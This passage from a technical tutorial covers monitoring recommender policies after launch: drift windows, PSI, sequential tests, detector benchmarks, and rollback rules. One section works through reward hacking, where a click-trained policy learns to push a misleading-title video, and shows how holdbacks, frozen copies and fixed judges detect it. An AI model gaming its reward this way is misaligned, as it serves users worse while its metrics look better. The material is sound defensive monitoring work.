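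If a policy's value is changing, recent records should get more weight. *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) works out the resulting trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the value changes by at most k from one record to the next. After t records, the bias of ordinary IPS can be as large as k(t − 1)/2, so more data can make the estimate worse. Averaging only the latest τ records limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2, but the variance is proportional to 1/τ.

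In the running example, suppose B's click rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, so the new policy's value falls by 0.0007 a day. The service logs 1,000 showings a day, and one day's estimate has a standard error of 0.019.

| Days of log used | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
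| 70 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.024 |

About 12 days is best here. With ten times the traffic the best window would be shorter, because noise would matter less.

Jagerman and colleagues tested this window and a second method, in which a record's weight gradually decreases with age. They simulated a music listener whose tastes moved through those of ten groups of real users. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

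| | Gradual change | Sudden changes | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPS | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Recent window | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Fading weights | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Forgetting old data helped a lot when tastes changed and did modest harm when they didn't. The researchers chose the window length by comparing estimates with the true values, which a real team doesn't have. Their adaptive versions, which estimate the speed of change from the log, did about as well, but they also had settings tuned using the true values.

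### Forecasting the next month

Data from a recent window give an estimate of the policy's value now, but a launch decision depends on its value later. One method, Prognosticator, estimates the policy's value in each past period and extends the trend. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) argues that such trends are often unreliable and uses recurring patterns instead.

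Suppose B's click rate is 15% on weekdays and 8% at weekends. The new policy is worth 0.135 on a weekday and 0.086 on a Saturday, and ordinary IPS would give the weekly average of 0.121 for both. To forecast next Saturday, an estimator that accounts for the weekly pattern applies the log-based correction only to past weekends and divides by weekends' share of the log. A reward model that includes the date as an input accounts for changes that the weekly pattern misses. Finer groupings, such as each day of the week in each season, reduce bias but leave fewer matching records, which increases noise.

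They also trained policies this way on a month of Kuaishou logs with 100 videos, and evaluated them off-policy on the following month's logs rather than in a live test. The best version earned an average watch ratio (time watched divided by the video's length) of 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best older method and 1.02 for training with IPS. The 1.67 and 1.48 results varied a lot between the ten runs. If the runs were independent, the lead of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could be due to chance.

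No method can forecast a change that has no precedent in the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives the example of media coverage that suddenly changes opinions of a product. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) warns that if changes are arbitrary, it may be impossible to say anything useful about future performance. Its method allows for changes caused by past recommendations, but only if those changes follow some regular structure.

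New items are a partial exception, because the service may already have shown them in another market. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) uses logs from those markets, such as other countries. Simply pooling the logs would apply one country's tastes to another, so the method groups similar markets, corrects for differences in users and policies within the group, and uses a reward model for whatever is specific to the target market. If the target market has no data on the item, the reward model's estimate of how local tastes differ is a guess.

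When forecasting fails, a team can still work out how large a change would reverse its decision. In the running example, the new policy stays ahead until B loses a third of its clicks or the minority who want A grows to more than twice its size. The team can check past items to see how often clicks fall by a third within a month. If most songs decline that quickly, a policy with a fixed preference for B is a poor choice for launch, however accurate the estimate.

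### What to track after launch

| Measurement | Example | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of keen users | Different people are arriving |
| Exposure | Share of showings that go to B | The policy or the catalogue has changed |
| Propensities | Recorded probability of B, against how often B appears | The logging is faulty, or a later filter overrides the policy |
| Calibration by item | Predicted and actual clicks on B | Responses have changed, or the model overrates B |
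| Predicted minus realised reward | Total predicted and total actual clicks | As above, for the whole service |
| Delayed outcomes | Active days in the following month | The reward may have stopped tracking the goal |

A reward model is calibrated if, among showings where it predicts a 15% chance of a click, users click about 15% of the time. If it predicts 15% for each of 700 showings of B, users should click about 105 times, give or take about 9. If B's click rate has fallen to 8%, the service will record about 56 clicks, and the problem will be obvious within a day.

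Drift can leave the total unchanged. Suppose A's click rate rises to 17% while B's falls to 12%. The new policy still earns 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.135, exactly as predicted, but the old policy would now earn 0.160. Only the item-by-item comparison shows that the new policy has become the worse one.

Recalibrating the model every night keeps its predictions useful, but it also hides drift by closing the gap between predicted and observed outcomes. Teams that do this should also score the same traffic with a frozen copy of the model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey about language models, recommends collecting cases with unusually high reward and weak independent validation. For a recommender, those might be items with many clicks and low survey ratings.

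### Distances between distributions

Monitoring software often compares today's data with a reference period using a single number. The population stability index (PSI) divides a quantity into bins and calculates

Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q),

where q is a bin's share in the reference period and p its share today. Teams commonly raise an alarm above 0.2. If keen users go from a half to three quarters of the audience, the PSI is 0.25 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.27, so the school holiday in the first example would set off the alarm.

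The size of the index has little to do with the harm. If B's click rate falls from 15% to 8%, the PSI for clicks on B is 0.05, far below the alarm level, even though the ranking of the policies has reversed. The launch itself intentionally raises B's share of exposure from 20% to 70%, which gives a PSI of 1.12. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of a related distance that engineers use when training language models, which measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the move was good or bad.

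PSI also rises by chance when there is little data. With ten bins and n records, it averages about 9/n when nothing has changed, or 0.18 for 50 records. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150 and on about 2 with 200. Singh also reports that a stricter significance level greatly reduced false alarms for other tests, but the detailed results are identical at the strict and ordinary levels, so they don't support that conclusion.

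### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Each test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a team runs one on each day's new data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it tests 20 measurements a day, it should expect about 30 false alarms a month. If it instead tests all the data so far each day, the results overlap, but the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is still about 28% for a single measurement.

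Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One kind uses the hypothetical gambler from the earlier betting bound, who now bets that B's click rate has fallen from 15% to 8%. The gambler starts with 1 unit. After each showing of B, the software multiplies the stake by

0.08/0.15 = 0.53 if the user clicks, or 0.92/0.85 = 1.08 if not.

If the true rate is still 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 0.53 + 0.85 × 1.08 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By a theorem about fair bets, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. So a team that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

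If the rate has fallen to 8%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.0225 per showing. The stake therefore reaches 20 after about 130 showings of B (ln 20/0.0225).

That assumes the drop happens on the first day. While B's rate stays at 15%, the gambler tends to lose, and after 1,000 showings the stake is so small that detecting a later drop would take about 1,330 more showings. The usual remedy is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is the idea behind CUSUM, a classic test for changes in factory output. Because the gambler can restart without limit, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the threshold has to be higher. With a threshold of 100,000, false alarms come at least 100,000 showings of B apart on average, and the test detects the drop in about 510 showings.

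*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) sets out the trade-off between delay and false alarms in choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold from 100,000 to a billion increases the delay by only 80%, to about 920 showings, so a busy service can make false alarms very rare with little extra delay. This test would mostly miss a fall in B to 12%, which suits the launch decision because the new policy is still better until B falls below 10%.

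The same idea works for estimates from logs. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* shows how to build one for a policy that isn't running yet. The team can update it every day and launch as soon as the new policy is clearly better. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses such sequences to pick the best of several policies.

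The method allows the mix of users and their responses to drift during the test, but it then estimates the average value so far, which changes slowly. After 100 days at 0.135 and ten at 0.086, that average is still 0.131. It is also a valid estimate of how the new policy would have performed throughout only if earlier recommendations did not cause the drift. If the old policy has been tiring people of A, we can't tell from the log how they would have responded after months of the new one.

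### How quickly detectors work

Oda compared several detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 records in which any change came halfway through. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window and discards the older part when they differ. DDM detects when a model's error rate rises above its previous low, and Page–Hinkley is related to CUSUM. Oda's own method trains one classifier to tell old records from new using only their inputs, and another using both inputs and outcomes. If adding outcomes helps to tell old records from new, responses to the same inputs have changed.

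| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay, in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one type of stream | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 500 to 1,650 |

The fastest detector in this table also raised the most false alarms. Oda raised none in 40 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The delays cover only the changes that each detector caught, so a detector that misses the difficult ones can look fast, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) adds that repeated alarms about one change should not count as false alarms.

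When outcomes arrived 1,000 records late, Oda's method took 2,300 records instead of 1,300 to detect a change in responses, but it detected changes in the inputs as quickly as before. A recommender team that measures satisfaction by 30-day activity will therefore learn about new dissatisfaction a month late, though it can still detect new users without that delay.

There is less evidence from working recommenders. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at the retailer Target. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of recommendations for relevance from 1 to 10. The software warns the team if the average score drops 1.5 points below the past week's average, or if the past week's average is one point below the past month's. Low scores led engineers to an error in a recommendation algorithm that affected rarely viewed products in a few categories. Those products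 got too little traffic for the error to show up clearly in overall clicks.

Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured delays or false alarms. A slow decline could go undetected. If the average score fell by half a point a week, or two points a month, the past week's average would stay only about 0.8 points below the past month's, and neither score check would ever fire. Comparing scores with a fixed reference from launch day avoids this.

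### Reward up, satisfaction down

Suppose three months after launch, clicks have risen from 0.135 to 0.150 per showing, while satisfied clicks have fallen from 0.108 to 0.087. These changes could have two quite different causes.

In the first, the drift comes from outside, because the users have changed while the policy has stayed the same. A holiday has given people more idle time, so they click both items more often (A 11.5%, B 16.5%), but only 58% of clicks satisfy them, down from 80%.

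The second is reward hacking, because the policy has changed and the users haven't. It has kept training on clicks and learned to show item C, the video with the misleading title. It now shows A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%, which gives 0.150 clicks and 0.087 satisfied clicks.

Three comparisons can separate drift from reward hacking. The first is with a concurrent holdback on the old policy. The second is with a copy of the new policy, frozen on launch day and serving another random group. The third is with a fixed independent judge, such as trained raters with unchanging instructions, who estimate from the items alone how many satisfied clicks the current recommendations should produce.

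| | At launch | After outside drift | After hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live policy, clicks | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Live policy, satisfied clicks | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Holdback, satisfied clicks | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.088 |
| Frozen copy, satisfied clicks | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| Judge's estimate for the live policy | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.087 |

External drift lowers satisfaction in every group, including the holdback and the frozen copy. The judge's estimate stays the same because the recommendations have not changed. Hacking lowers satisfaction only under the live policy, and the judge's estimate falls too, provided the judge does not share the reward's errors.

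Telling drift from reward hacking matters because they call for opposite remedies. Rolling back to the old policy after the holiday drift would cut satisfied clicks further, from 0.087 to 0.073, while rolling back to the launch version after the hacking would restore them to 0.108.

The comparisons need very different amounts of data. To detect the hacking with 80% probability in a single test, the team would need satisfaction data from about 3,100 showings each of the live policy and the frozen copy. Comparing the live policy with the holdback, whose satisfaction is only 0.001 higher, would take about 1.25 million showings each. But the frozen copy can't reveal hacking that was already present at launch, because it has the same fault, so the team would need the holdback or the judge to detect it.

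The judge has to stay fixed as well. A language model accessed through a company's interface can change without notice, and small changes matter. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt tuned for another model, its ability to separate bad recommendations from good ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. Rescoring the same set of old recommendations from time to time shows whether the judge's scoring has changed.

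If a model's predictions supply the reward, comparing predicted and realised reward can also help distinguish drift from reward hacking. After outside drift, predictions for the same items stay the same while responses fall. When a policy exploits the model's errors, predictions rise but responses do not rise with them. If the gap also opens on the frozen copy's traffic, it must come from something other than the latest training.

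### When the policy causes the drift

These tests assume that the change comes either from the world or from the policy's choices. Policy-caused drift is both.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift, because the trained policy produces examples unlike those the reward model learned from. By this account, a policy that shifts toward items the reward model overrates causes drift in that model's inputs. A monitor on exposure would raise the same alarm for this shift as for a change in the catalogue.

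Changes in users are harder to classify because they can match neither pattern in the table. In the earlier case, people who see B most of the time tire of it and click it on only 8% of showings. The live policy and the frozen copy both drop to 0.086, because both have been showing their users B. The holdback stays at 0.110, and the judge's estimate doesn't change because B is the same song.

A swap can show whether the users have changed. The team moves some randomly chosen users from the frozen copy to the old policy, and some from the holdback to the frozen copy. If exposure has tired people of B, the first group will start at 0.096 instead of the holdback's 0.110, and the second will start at 0.135 instead of the frozen copy's 0.086. If the cause were a fault in the launch version that affects everyone equally, both groups would immediately match the users already on the policy they moved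 to.

Gower-Winter and colleagues developed a more general test on the same principle. For a fixed period, the system assigns predictions to groups of cases regardless of what its model would predict, then swaps the predictions between groups. If a type of case becomes more common whenever the system predicts a certain outcome for it, the predictions are causing drift. In simulations, detection improved with longer periods and stronger effects. When the predictions had no such effect, the test still raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although its significance level was 1%. The test also requires serving some users by an arbitrary rule.

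Neither test works well when creators cause the change. If they respond to the new policy by giving songs like B misleading titles, satisfaction falls in every group that shares the catalogue. The holdback and the frozen copy would both suggest outside drift, and only the judge's lower estimate would suggest a problem with the items. A team could confirm the cause by giving each version a separate part of the catalogue.

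Whether these cases count as hacking depends on the goal, as it does when a policy changes people's tastes. When deciding what to do, it is more useful to know whether turning off the policy would stop the damage.

### Alarms, retraining and rollback

The right response depends on what caused the alarm. If only the mix of users has changed, the team can recalculate the policies' values for the new mix and may not need to do anything else. If users are responding differently for reasons outside the recommender, retraining on recent data should help. If the policy is exploiting a flaw in its reward, retraining on the same reward will make the problem worse, so the team should stop training, restore an earlier version and correct the reward. If the data are corrupted, the team should also restore an earlier version, and wait to retrain until the data are clean.

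Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a rule that makes some of these distinctions. The rule retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the training records have outcomes, and the current model has become measurably less accurate. If any condition fails, it alerts a person instead. A retrained model first handles 20% of traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays ready. The system rolls back if the new model is less accurate by a set margin or the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback, it blocks retraining for a while. A severe loss of accuracy overrides the block, unless corruption was the cause.

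The tests used 13 data streams, none from a recommender, and counted each retraining as a set number of prediction errors. When that number was five or less, always retraining beat the rule on 12 of the streams. On four streams, the rule beat always retraining, retraining at every alarm and never retraining, but only when the number fell within a certain range, such as 41 to 1,013 on one of them. When a retraining counted as one error, removing the trial stages, and with them the rollbacks, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. Even on a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, where rollbacks occurred, the rule lost to the policies that kept retraining.

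This is a reason not to roll back at every drift alarm, but it is less relevant to reward hacking. In those experiments the outcomes were the true goal, so frequent retraining usually moved the model in the right direction, but a recommender that retrains on clicks moves towards item C.

The trial stages also take time, because the system has to wait for outcomes once before it retrains and again in each of the two stages. If the outcome is 30-day activity, the waiting alone takes 90 days, and Sadeghian and colleagues expect their method to do badly when the next change arrives before the cycle ends. A recommender team therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on outcomes, such as invalid items, a sudden narrowing of what the policy shows, or a fall in the judge's estimate. These can pause training automatically, since a false alarm would only delay it.

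A full rollback needs stronger evidence and a clear choice of version. The team could require a confidence sequence for the difference in satisfied clicks (live policy minus frozen copy) to lie wholly below an agreed tolerance, such as −0.005. It would then restore the launch version, going back to the old policy only if the holdback is also doing better than the frozen copy. Where the policy may have changed its users, it makes sense to roll back a random half of them first, because people who have tired of B will not recover as soon as the software changes.
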